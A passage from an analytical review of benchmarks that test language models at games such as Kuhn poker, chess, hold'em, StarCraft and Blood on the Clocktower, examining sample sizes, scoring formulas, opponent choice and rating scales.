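In Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim, which have no chance moves or hidden information, every model scored about −1. A model with a true win rate of 6% would win at least one of 50 matches about 95% of the time, so luck can't explain these scores. The same models did well against a player that moved at random. When Duan and colleagues reviewed 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand, the most common error, at 45%, was a reasonable plan followed by a move that could not carry it out. In a third of cases, GPT-4 missed an immediate win or loss.

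Part of this result no longer holds for newer models. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) extended GTBench and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. All three played Nim optimally and Tic-Tac-Toe almost optimally. In Connect Four, however, each lost all ten games against a search program with 5,000 playouts per move. They made about 10 moves on average before losing, although perfect play by both sides takes the game to its 41st move.

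### Were models competitive at games of chance?

Most scores in GTBench's other games were near 0, and GPT-4 beat the search program at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues concluded that models "remain competitive" in games of chance, but a model can score near 0 without playing well.

One problem is too few matches. With 50 matches, the margin of error on the win rate is 14 percentage points, or 0.28 on the NRA scale, far more than the 0.11 that a perfect Pig player would average against someone who always stops at 20.

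Luck also weakens the search program, which scores each move by the share of playouts won after it. Even if all 1,000 playouts went to one move, its estimated win rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In Pig, the win rates for rolling and holding can differ by less than that.

Kuhn poker has a further problem, which is that the formula for zero-sum games counts hands won and ignores how many chips changed hands. The game uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each player normally puts in one chip, and a bet adds one more. Suppose a player always bets and never folds. The best reply is to fold the jack and call with the other two cards:

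| Opponent's card | Opponent's average result | Share of hands the reckless player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 chip | 100% |
| Queen | 0 | 50% |
| King | +2 chips | 0% |
| Average | +⅓ chip | 50% |

The reckless player loses a third of a chip per hand, a terrible result, but its NRA is 0 because it wins half the hands. Even a perfect opponent can't lower that score, because a player who never folds wins every hand in which it has the higher card.

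Some models do play this rigidly. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three small open models in five games with hidden information. It examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation, and in 10 of them the model never varied its action. Those results were at temperature 0. Such rigid play was less common at 0.2, the temperature used in GTBench.

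In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fixed opponent is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last choice. It never betrays more often than the other player, so it can never finish with the higher total. It can fall behind by at most the value of one betrayal, so in a long match the two totals end up close together however the model plays.

It is also unclear how strong the search program was when information was hidden. To play out a hand of poker, it needs either access to the opponent's card or an assumption about it. With an assumed card, its estimates are less reliable. A program that always picks the move with the highest estimate may also become predictable in a game that rewards mixed strategies. Because Kuhn poker has a known solution, a match against an equilibrium player would show how well the program plays it.

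### The exception of Liar's Dice

Liar's Dice doesn't fit the claim that models are competitive at games of chance, because models scored close to −1 against the search program, as they had in the board games. In GTBench's version, each player has one hidden die, and the players take turns making higher claims about the two dice until one challenges the other's claim.

Duan and colleagues explained that two-player Liar's Dice has "very limited stochasticity", so it resembles a game with complete information. But Kuhn poker, where models scored near 0, involves even less chance. Players who have seen their own card face only two possibilities for their opponent's card, compared with six for the opponent's die in Liar's Dice. Kingston and colleagues chose one-die Liar's Dice for their tests because players have to keep revising their beliefs during the bidding.

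One possible explanation is that the models made very poor bids. Another is that the program could see the hidden die. Duan and colleagues describe a search that starts from the current state of the game and has no step for guessing hidden information. If the program copied the true state, it could have caught every false bid. The same knowledge would help less in Kuhn poker, where a player who knows the opponent has a king still can't win the hand unless the opponent folds. The published description is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

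GTBench's "probabilistic" games are also very mixed. In Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, chance acts only at the start, and players then have to reason about what is hidden. In the auction, chance sets how much each bidder values the item. Pig is the only one in which players keep rolling dice during play. GTBench also puts the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in this group, on the grounds that it too involves "stochasticity in the gameplay", although the paper's own table labels it deterministic. An average over these games can't show how well models handle chance. GTBench therefore provides strong evidence that the models of 2024 were bad at simple board games, but weak evidence that they were any good at games of chance.

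### A ladder of graded programs

A single opponent can be too strong or too weak to distinguish between models, so *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses programs ranked into levels of increasing strength in each of eight games. The programs come from Botzone, an online platform where people have submitted more than 200,000 game-playing programs. Level 0 moves at random, and each later level should usually beat the one below it in 70% to 90% of games, a gap of about 150 to 380 Elo points. Where possible, a level contains several programs that work in different ways, so a model can't advance by exploiting the quirks of one program.

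A model moves up if it wins at least half of its decisive games at a level. Its final rating shows the level it reached and how far it got within it. The published percentages are double the actual win rates. For example, DeepSeek-3.2's 93.8% at level 2 of Texas Hold'em means it won 30 of 64 games.

Fixed opponents also reduce the computation needed for a large evaluation. If *N* models all play each other, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairings. If they play *k* fixed programs instead, there are at most N × k. With 40 models and ten programs, that is 400 pairings instead of 780, and another model adds 10 pairings instead of 40. Each game also needs less computation, since only one side calls a language model. With few models, fixed programs may not reduce the number of pairings, because five models form only ten pairs.

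Li and colleagues ran 32 games per pairing in the board games and 64 in the card games, where they swapped seats and used the same shuffles for every model. This duplicate format removes only part of the luck, although they write that it "eliminates luck as a confounding variable". With 64 games, the margin of error at an even score would be about 12 percentage points if the games were independent.

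The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the five main models overall, did against increasingly strong opponents. The figures are actual win rates and leave out draws.

| Game | Chance moves | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | No | 100% | 100% | 90% | 59% | 13% |
| Ataxx (capturing territory) | No | 100% | 100% | 93% | 55% | 34% |
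| Fight the Landlord | Yes | 88% | 69% | 50% | 25% | |
| Mahjong | Yes | 71% | 63% | 45% | | |
| Texas Hold'em | Yes | 53% | 50% | 52% | | |

Fixed opponents are still useful in games that involve chance. In Fight the Landlord, a three-player card game, Gemini's win rate falls steadily with each level, much as it does in the board games. The game also separates the models. At level 1, Gemini won 56 of 64 games and DeepSeek-3.2 won 27, a difference too large to be luck.

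Hold'em is the exception. Gemini's win rate hardly changes over the three levels, yet Li and colleagues count it as having topped the ladder. A match consists of 20 hands, and the player with more chips at the end wins. The five main models won only 52 of 80 matches against the program that moves at random, compared with all 80 in Gomoku, and DeepSeek-3.2 only broke even. Luck in such short matches may not fully explain these results, because if the hold'em programs meet the 70% standard, the stronger ones can consistently beat the weaker ones despite it. Li and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of strong public programs for hold'em. Gemini also raised and went all-in less often than the other models, which may have kept many of its matches close.

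In chess, the gaps between levels were too wide. No main model lost to the random player, but four of the five lost all 32 games at level 1. The fifth, GPT-5.2, drew 28 games, won three and lost one. Because the rating ignores draws, it moved up to level 2 on the basis of the four decisive games, and it lost all 32 games there.

### Language models against poker algorithms

Poker programs make more demanding opponents, since researchers have studied the game for decades. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on Leduc Hold'em and Limit Texas Hold'em. Leduc Hold'em is a miniature poker game with one private card per player and one shared card, and Limit Texas Hold'em uses a full deck and fixed bet sizes.

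Three of the opponents, NFSP, DQN and DMC, learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The fourth, CFR+, is a solver that plays through the game many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, called that action's "regret". It chooses actions with higher regret more often, and its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Limit Texas Hold'em has too many situations for this to be practical, so Dai and colleagues used DeepCFR there, which estimates the regrets with a neural network.

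Each model played 50 games with fixed random seeds against each program, then played them again with the seats swapped. The table shows the chips each model won or lost over the 100 games. In Limit Hold'em, the big blind is two chips. The last row shows the results for a model with access to a solver.

| Model | Leduc: NFSP | Leduc: DMC | Leduc: CFR+ | Limit: NFSP | Limit: DMC | Limit: DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
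| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −73 | −68.5 | −53.5 | −144 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −25 | +6 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | −22 | −24 | +43 | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | −43 | −8 | −40.5 | −32 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | −33.5 | −8 | −105 | −58 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with solver | +11.5 | +1 | −3 | +60.5 | +61.5 | −5 |

Without a solver, all eight models lost to CFR+ and DeepCFR. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of how important game-theoretic reasoning is, and say that large models can exploit opponents that don't play an equilibrium. Their results support this for NFSP and DQN, which several models beat. But all eight also lost to DMC in both games, and DMC is not an equilibrium solver. (The text of the paper credits GPT-4o with winnings that its table gives to GPT-4.1-mini.)

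Many of the individual results are too small to interpret. If the result of one Leduc hand has a standard deviation of three chips, the margin of error over 100 independent hands is 1.96 × 3 × √100, or about 59 chips. Swapping seats may reduce this margin somewhat, but GPT-4o's loss of 8 chips to CFR+ could still easily be luck. All eight models lost, which is better evidence, but they played the same deals, so their results aren't independent. The GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Kingston and colleagues describe, uses AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on measured winnings in matches against a near-equilibrium poker program.

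An equilibrium opponent also misses certain weaknesses. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player who holds the queen and faces a bet calls a third of the time. Against this player, betting with the jack as a bluff loses one chip on average:

½ × (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2) − ½ × 2 = −1.

Passing with a jack and then folding to any bet also loses one chip, so a model that bluffs with every jack does no worse than one that bluffs occasionally. An adaptive opponent would start calling with every queen, and the constant bluffing would then lose more chips. Kingston and colleagues therefore use several opponents, including one that always bets and one that estimates the hidden cards and plays the best reply, because each exposes different mistakes.

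Dai and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. GPT-4o, for instance, described a king and a ten as a weak hand, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

To deal with such errors, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to consult a solver, which returned a recommended action along with figures such as the hand's chance of winning. The model first learned from about 5,000 examples, then from rewards for calling the tool correctly and choosing the solver's action. Its loss to CFR+ in Leduc Hold'em fell from 68.5 chips to 3, and its loss to DeepCFR in Limit Hold'em fell from 101 to 5. Equally good players break even on average, so these results are about what a model would get by copying the solver. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional mistakes in calling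 the tool, but differences this small could also be luck. The improvement mainly shows that the model can use the tool reliably. Training without the solver helped less, leaving the model 34 chips behind CFR+ in Leduc Hold'em.

### Having the model write the player

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) uses a language model to turn a game's rules into code, which Monte Carlo tree search then uses to choose moves. This method beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in every full-information game in the test. It also played about as well as a search program that used the game's actual code. A model that loses to search when playing directly can therefore still write the rules as code accurately enough to support a strong search player.

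Programs take little compute to run, so researchers can repeat their games many times and average out much of the luck. But the same model can write a good program on one attempt and a bad one on another, so researchers also need to have each model write several programs.

In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs for Gomoku, Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge. The programs played each other rather than a fixed set of opponents. After each of the first three rounds, the models received the match records, the rankings and their rivals' code, and could revise their own programs. Fu and colleagues scored each version against every version from all four rounds, then measured how quickly each model's programs improved.

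Of six models using the same simple tools, five improved at hold'em over the four rounds and five got worse at chess. Claude's chess program won 90% of its first-round games, but its score then fell by about 6 percentage points per round. In hold'em, some models abandoned their own approach and copied a rival's, and the gap between the programs narrowed. The main experiment followed only one sequence of revisions per model, so some of these changes may reflect a single lucky or unlucky rewrite. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar contest with poker programs at six-player tables and averaged several trials to reduce the effect of luck.

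McPheeters (2026) went back to fixed opponents in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*. Each model writes five programs, with one hour for each, that play StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Each program plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, which are ten competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs. An earlier version gave the models Elo ratings based partly on games against each other. McPheeters replaced these with win rates against the fixed opponents, so that scores stay comparable over time and adding a model doesn't require replaying old games.

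In October 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its 270 games against the three strongest programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the games were independent. These programs took the top three places in the 2023 AIIDE StarCraft tournament (*AIIDE 2023*). Their developers also had far longer than an hour to write them, so the comparison doesn't show what a model could achieve with more time.

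Results varied between runs even though each score is based on hundreds of games. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all averaged between 37% and 39%, too close to rank with five runs each.

The models can practise during the hour against the same programs that later determine their scores. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest programs. Some of that practice may teach a model to beat those particular programs rather than to play StarCraft well. Matches against unfamiliar programs would help distinguish the two.

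## Evidence from matches between models

A fixed program stays at the same strength while models improve, so the best models may eventually beat it every time. Matches between models avoid this because the opponents improve too, and they are also adaptive. However, a model's score then depends on which other models took part.

The most detailed results of this kind come from Kaggle Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the results of its chess, poker and Werewolf tournaments in September 2026, which used models that were current in February. Newer models have since overtaken them, but the results can still help show whether a model that does well at one game also does well at another.

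### Chess without a list of legal moves

Eleven models played chess. Each pair played 40 games, with each model playing white in half of them. Google had promised more than a hundred matches per pair in the platform's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which would have cut the margin of error for a pair from about 15 percentage points to 10.

On each turn, the harness gives the model the current position and all the moves so far, both in standard chess notation, but no list of legal moves, and prompts it for its strongest move. If the model proposes an illegal move, the harness returns only a message that the move is not legal. The model gets three retries and loses the game if all three fail.

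Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with an Elo rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297. A 28-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 54%, and the two models' 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. OpenAI's o3 was a distant third with 1009.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move, so they could see when games were decided. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of illegal moves came in the first half, perhaps because models have memorized standard openings. A common illegal move left the model's own king in check.

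The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. If a fifth of a model's attempts were illegal and errors were independent, a 42-move game would involve about ten retries, and 6.5% of games would include four illegal attempts in a row. Real errors cluster in difficult positions, which makes four in a row more likely. A low chess rating can therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the board as well as poor choices among legal moves.

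### Poker in episodes of 100 hands

Ten of the models also played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each pair played 10,000 deals in duplicate, for a total of 20,000 hands. Both players started every hand with 100 big blinds.

The harness reveals both players' private cards after every hand, even when one of them folds, so a player who folds to a bluff finds out immediately. In ordinary poker, the bluff would usually stay secret. Revealing the cards gives models more to learn from, but it also makes opponents easier to read than usual.

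The published scores pool all 100 hands of an episode, so they don't show whether models used their record of earlier hands. Comparing the early and late hands of each episode would be a better test, since a model that adapts faster than its opponent should win more as the episode goes on.

GPT-5.2 finished first, winning 46.6 BB/100 (95% interval 40 to 54). It was the only model with a winning record against every opponent, taking 57% to 76% of episodes in each pairing.

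Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2 BB/100, and its betting suggests that it was too cautious. As the big blind, it folded to 43.8% of opening raises, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. A player posts the big blind in half of all hands, and Gemini's opponents raised about 87% of the time on average across the tournament. At that rate, folding would cost Gemini about

50 × 0.87 × 0.438 ≈ 19 big blinds per 100 hands.

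The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 3. Some of Gemini's folds must have been correct, because playing a bad hand can lose more than the blind. But the difference of 16 is large enough to matter, because only 62 BB/100 separated the two models.

Playing a larger share of its hands isn't enough for a model to win. GPT-5 mini raised 98.3% of the time when it had the first chance to bet, more often than any other model, but lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands.

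### Chess and poker rankings compared

The table lists the ten models that played both games, in order of chess rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 played only chess, where it ranked between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Model | Chess rating | Chess rank | Poker, BB/100 | Poker rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1 | −15.2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 2 | +5.5 | 6 |
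| o3 | 1009 | 3 | +29.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 4 | +46.6 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 5 | +27.1 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 6 | −19.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 7 | −94.9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 8 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 9 | +12.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 10 | −10.1 | 7 |

The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With ten models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro Preview raises the correlation only to 0.42.

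The most striking reversal is between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. At chess, Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads by 392 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 90%. At poker, GPT-5.2 finished far ahead, and the two models' 95% intervals are too far apart for luck to explain the reversal. A deterministic game such as chess therefore can't substitute for poker, even if the aim is only to rank models.

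The random deals may not be the cause, because poker also hides cards and the harness treats the two games differently. A model that repeatedly makes illegal moves in chess loses the game, but in poker a second illegal action in a row only makes it check or fold. The poker prompt, which professional players helped to develop, also tells the model what kind of strategy to follow. Gemini's excessive folding could come from misjudging the odds, misreading opponents or a general reluctance to take risks. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers would need to compare two games that differ only in that respect, such as the same board game with and without dice.

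In Werewolf, two werewolves who know each other try to avoid detection by six other players, and all eight discuss and vote on whom to eliminate. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, Gemini 3 Flash Preview second and GPT-5 mini last. Although the game assigns roles at random and keeps them secret, its ranking correlates more strongly with the chess ranking (0.62) than with the poker ranking (0.21). With only eight models, these correlations are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that any game with chance and hidden information will produce a ranking like poker's.

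### How Grok 4 came third while losing most of its pairings

Grok 4 came third at poker but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini, which finished last, had a winning record against two. The results differ because the ranking adds up chips, while the winning records count who won each episode.

Large wins against a few opponents can produce this result. The figure for total winnings is an average over nine pairings, so a model that won 244 BB/100 from one opponent and broke even against the other eight would average 27.1, the same as Grok 4. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's score to large wins against a few opponents. Its 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini was the most one-sided result in the tournament.

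The summaries can also rank the two players differently within a single pairing. A player who wins 40 episodes by 150 big blinds each and loses 60 by 50 each has a losing record but finishes 3,000 big blinds ahead, or 30 BB/100. Grok 4's frequent re-raising may have led to some results of this kind. It re-raised 56.7% of the opening raises it faced as the big blind, which tends to create large pots.

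GPT-5 mini strongly affected the whole leaderboard. Every chip one model wins comes from another, so the ten scores add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of the losses. The other nine models averaged +10.5 BB/100. Without GPT-5 mini, they would have averaged zero, and some of those with positive scores might have shown a loss.

Total winnings are the fairer measure of how well the models played, because the prompt told them to maximize their expected winnings. The record against each opponent is more useful for predicting which of two models would win an episode. The ten-game version of Game Arena from November 2026 records only who won each episode, so a model with results like Grok 4's would probably rank lower there.

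### Was duplicate play new to tests of language models?

Dai and colleagues used duplicate play in February 2026 in their matches between language models and poker algorithms. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, whose paper appeared later, write that to their knowledge nobody had used it to benchmark language models at poker.

The two projects overlapped. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives 4 February as the planned release date for the final poker leaderboard. Game Arena may still have been the first to use duplicate play in poker matches between language models. Softmax describes another poker ladder for language models that plays every deck twice with the table rotated, but the description is undated, so it is unclear which came first.

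### A war on a hidden map

*Age of LLM*, the two-player war game, hides much more information than poker does. Players can't see large parts of the map and never learn how much uranium their opponent has. The harness shows the model its current view, the results of its last turn and recent diplomatic messages, so the model has to work out the rest of the situation again each turn.

Ricci ran 54 matches between 15 models. A player can win by launching a nuclear strike that the opponent doesn't match, by destroying the enemy base with tanks, or by getting the opponent to accept an ultimatum. A strike requires a finished silo, knowledge of where the enemy base is and, in all these matches, 25 units of uranium.

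Nuclear strikes decided 46 of the matches, tanks four and ultimatums three, and one match ended in an agreed peace. Nuclear strikes still decided 78% of the 36 matches played under later rules, which made tank attacks easier. Tank victories took an average of 12.3 turns, compared with 18.9 for nuclear victories.

No losing player launched a strike. Ricci doesn't treat this as a failure of deterrence, because launches stay secret until the end of the turn, so the loser had no warning. Most matches were races to get a working silo and enough uranium, so winning requires less understanding of the opponent than a reader might expect from the map and the diplomacy.

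Illegal actions give more direct evidence about how well models handle hidden information. The game rejected 295 of 5,258 actions, and in about 58% of these cases the model had lost track of the map, for example by giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, at 1.1%, but won two of its five matches. Grok 4.3 had the highest, at 8.6%, and lost all four of its matches. Across the 15 models, those with higher error rates tended to score fewer points, but the correlation of −0.35 could easily be due to chance.

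The models accepted few diplomatic offers, agreeing to one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. Refusing peace often makes sense under the scoring rules. A win earns three points, a draw one and a defeat none, so a player who would otherwise either win or lose should turn down a draw if the chance of winning is above one in three.

The only successful peace offer relied on a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have 25 units of uranium and threatened to launch, but it was one unit short. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted the draw.

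The ranking is much less informative than these details. GPT-5.5 came first by winning all seven of its matches, but a model with a true win rate of 65% would do that about 5% of the time. At least 51 of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models never met. Each model played between three and 15 matches, against a different mix of opponents. The rules also changed during data collection, and the prompt contained two pieces of tactical advice that Ricci later removed.

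Ricci calls the ranking preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pair with the sides swapped. For 15 models, that would take 2,100 matches.

### Small arenas in two video games

The evidence is also thin in the two video-game arenas in *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In one, eight models fought each other at Street Fighter III, with the same character on both sides and three rounds per pair. Minitron-8B, an open model with only about eight billion parameters, got the highest Elo rating. But against the game's own fighters it scored 23%, compared with 33% for both o3-mini and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

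Park and colleagues suggest that an adversary may change the game's dynamics, so that success against built-in fighters doesn't carry over. Luck is another possibility. If all eight models were equally good, there would be about a 45% chance of one winning at least six of its seven matches, and a 6% chance of one winning all seven.

In the StarCraft II arena, each of seven models played one round against each of the other six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, with GPT-4o and Minitron-8B in the next group. Yet against the built-in programs, GPT-4o had won all of its games and Minitron-8B had won none. If this contrast held up over many more rounds, it would mean that results against fixed programs are a poor guide to results between models. With so few rounds, it is only a reason to investigate further. All these models are now long out of date.

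### Progress in a game of team deception

Newer models have played in a tournament of Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf. The evil players know their teammates, and one of them, the Demon, secretly kills a player each night. The good players don't know whom to trust. They win by executing the Demon, so each day they discuss their information and vote on a player to execute. Each player has a role with its own power, and some powers produce false or misleading information.

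*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The best model was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the year's first flagship model, released in February. That lead corresponds to winning 92% of games.

One of Astra's games shows successful teamwork between evil players. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still help the team after its death, suggested that the Demon accuse it. The other players executed the teammate, and a good player then used a power to confirm that it had been evil. This made the Demon look honest, and it became the most trusted player in the game, which the evil team won.

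In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the Demon's teammates would take over the role if the Demon died. That teammate called for the Demon's execution and added that if the game continued afterwards, the group should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would have made the evil team win. The Saint agreed, sure that the game was about to end.

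These examples show that models can coordinate a deception over several days of play. Patel chose them because they were striking, so they don't show how often models do this.

Patel takes the rating gap as evidence of better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. The gap can't separate these abilities, because a team whose members each reason better would win more often even if they coordinated no better. Copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than a mixed team, since they tend to reason alike.

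The size of the gap is also uncertain. If ten models had taken part, for example, each pair would have met only eight or nine times in the 386 games. Even so, the comparison between February and September is fairer than most because both models played in the same tournament under the same rules. The two models come from different companies, so the gap reflects progress among leading models rather than one developer's improvement.

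### What ratings leave out

Only the differences between Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings are meaningful. Game Arena's chess scale sets the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero. If that model were removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 would become zero and every other rating would fall by 122 points.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, sets the average at 1500 instead. If a ninth model joined eight others on such a scale with a strength 180 points above their average, the average would rise by 20 points. Resetting it to 1500 would then lower each of the original eight by 20 points, even though they played no worse.

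Tournament results therefore don't show how strong the winner is by any outside standard. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly address this for chess by also playing the models against Stockfish at several skill levels. They warn that the resulting estimates are less reliable for models weaker than the lowest level or stronger than the highest.

Playing a fixed opponent instead of other models can even reverse two models' order. Gemini 3 Pro Preview won Game Arena's chess tournament, well ahead of GPT-5.2. But in *BotzoneBench*, it lost every game to a weak chess program near the bottom of the benchmark's ladder, while GPT-5.2 usually drew with the same program. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 is better at chess, because the harnesses differed and a single program may suit one model's style.

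Poker winnings depend just as much on the opponents. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports a January 2026 tournament in which GPT-5.2 won 143 BB/100, about three times its score in Game Arena. It played 5,000 hands, compared with 180,000 in Game Arena, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The margin of error for 5,000 hands is about 36 BB/100, based on the standard deviation that Burch and colleagues measured for a poker program. The opponents also differed and included Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could buy more chips when they ran out.

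The competing models also change over time. Chessdom lists the eight models in Game Arena's first chess event in 2025, which o3 won. Of these, only o3 and Grok 4 were still competing in February 2026, when o3 came third, 316 points behind the leader. Its new opponents were enough to explain the drop, so o3 had not necessarily become worse at chess. Kelly points to the gains of Gemini 3 over Gemini 2.5 as a sign that the leaderboard can track progress. That comparison is reasonable if both generations have played each other or enough of the same opponents, but not if it only uses their scores from separate tournaments.

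According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), the platform had a leaderboard for Four in a Row by the end of March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview entered it in first place, 199 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which corresponds to an expected score of 76% against that model. GPT-5.4 entered in second place. By November, the suite had grown to ten games.

The same digest reports that Claude Opus 4.6 entered the poker leaderboard in second place with winnings of 31.9 BB/100. If it played the ten earlier models equally often, they lost 31.9 BB/100 to it on average. Each of them would now have ten opponents instead of nine, so their scores would fall by an average of about 3.2 BB/100, and they would appear to have declined even if their play had not changed.

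A Bradley–Terry rating is less sensitive to this, because a newcomer should have little effect on the gap between two older models if one strength score per model describes the results well. The rating still needs enough matches to link old and new models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that linking them becomes harder as developers withdraw older models, since a withdrawn model can't play its replacements.

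## Evidence from solved positions and generated games

A rating from matches depends on the other players and on luck. An evaluator can avoid both problems by testing models on positions whose best moves have been worked out in advance. A model gets full credit for a good decision even if it then loses to a lucky card. This works only if a solver can handle the game, and even then a position may have no single best move.

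### Kuhn poker by hand

Kuhn poker, one of the games in GTBench, is small enough to solve with pen and paper. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player passes or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds. If the first player passes, the second player can pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds.

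In the simplest equilibrium, the first player always passes first. The second player then always bets with the king, always passes with the queen, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. Facing a bet, the first player always calls with the king, calls with the queen a third of the time, and always folds the jack.

Each of these frequencies leaves the other player with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Let *b* be the probability that the second player bluffs with a jack. A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of 2(b − 1)/(1 + b). This equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3. The first player should always fold the queen if the second player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the second player bluffs more often.

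The calling frequency works the same way. If the first player calls with the queen a third of the time, a second player who holds the jack loses one chip on average, whether they bluff or pass.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the first pass | First player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | The second player passes | −1 |
| Jack | King | The second player bets, the first folds | −1 |
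| Queen | Jack | The second player bluffs a third of the time | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | The second player bets, the first calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | The second player bluffs a third of the time, the first calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | The second player passes | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the averages add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. This loss comes from acting first, and no strategy avoids it against a perfect opponent. The first player has other equilibrium strategies that lose the same amount. In these, the player bluffs with up to a third of jacks, bets the king three times as often as the jack, and calls more often with the queen.

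### When two moves are equally good

Suppose an evaluator tests how a player holding the queen responds to a bet, and marks "fold" as correct because the equilibrium strategy folds two times out of three. The table compares three first players who differ only in this decision.

| With the queen, facing a bet | Score for the decision | Average per hand against equilibrium play | Average against the best counter-strategy |
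|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | −1/18 | −1/6 |
| Folds two-thirds of the time | 67% | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Always calls | 0% | −1/18 | −1/6 |

The player who always folds the queen and the player who always calls with it are equally easy to beat, but one gets full marks and the other gets none. An opponent who knows their strategies will bluff with every jack against the player who always folds and never bluff against the one who always calls. The only player without a weakness scores 67%.

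The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against the opponent who does best against it. For the player who always folds the queen, it is −1/18 − (−1/6) = 1/9 of a chip per hand, or about 11 chips per 100 hands. For the equilibrium player it is zero.

Regret instead measures how many chips a single move gives up compared with the best alternative, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the hand. Folding and calling with the queen both have zero regret, so scoring by regret is fairer than marking one of them wrong. However, it can't detect a player who always makes the same choice.

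### Poker decisions labelled by a solver

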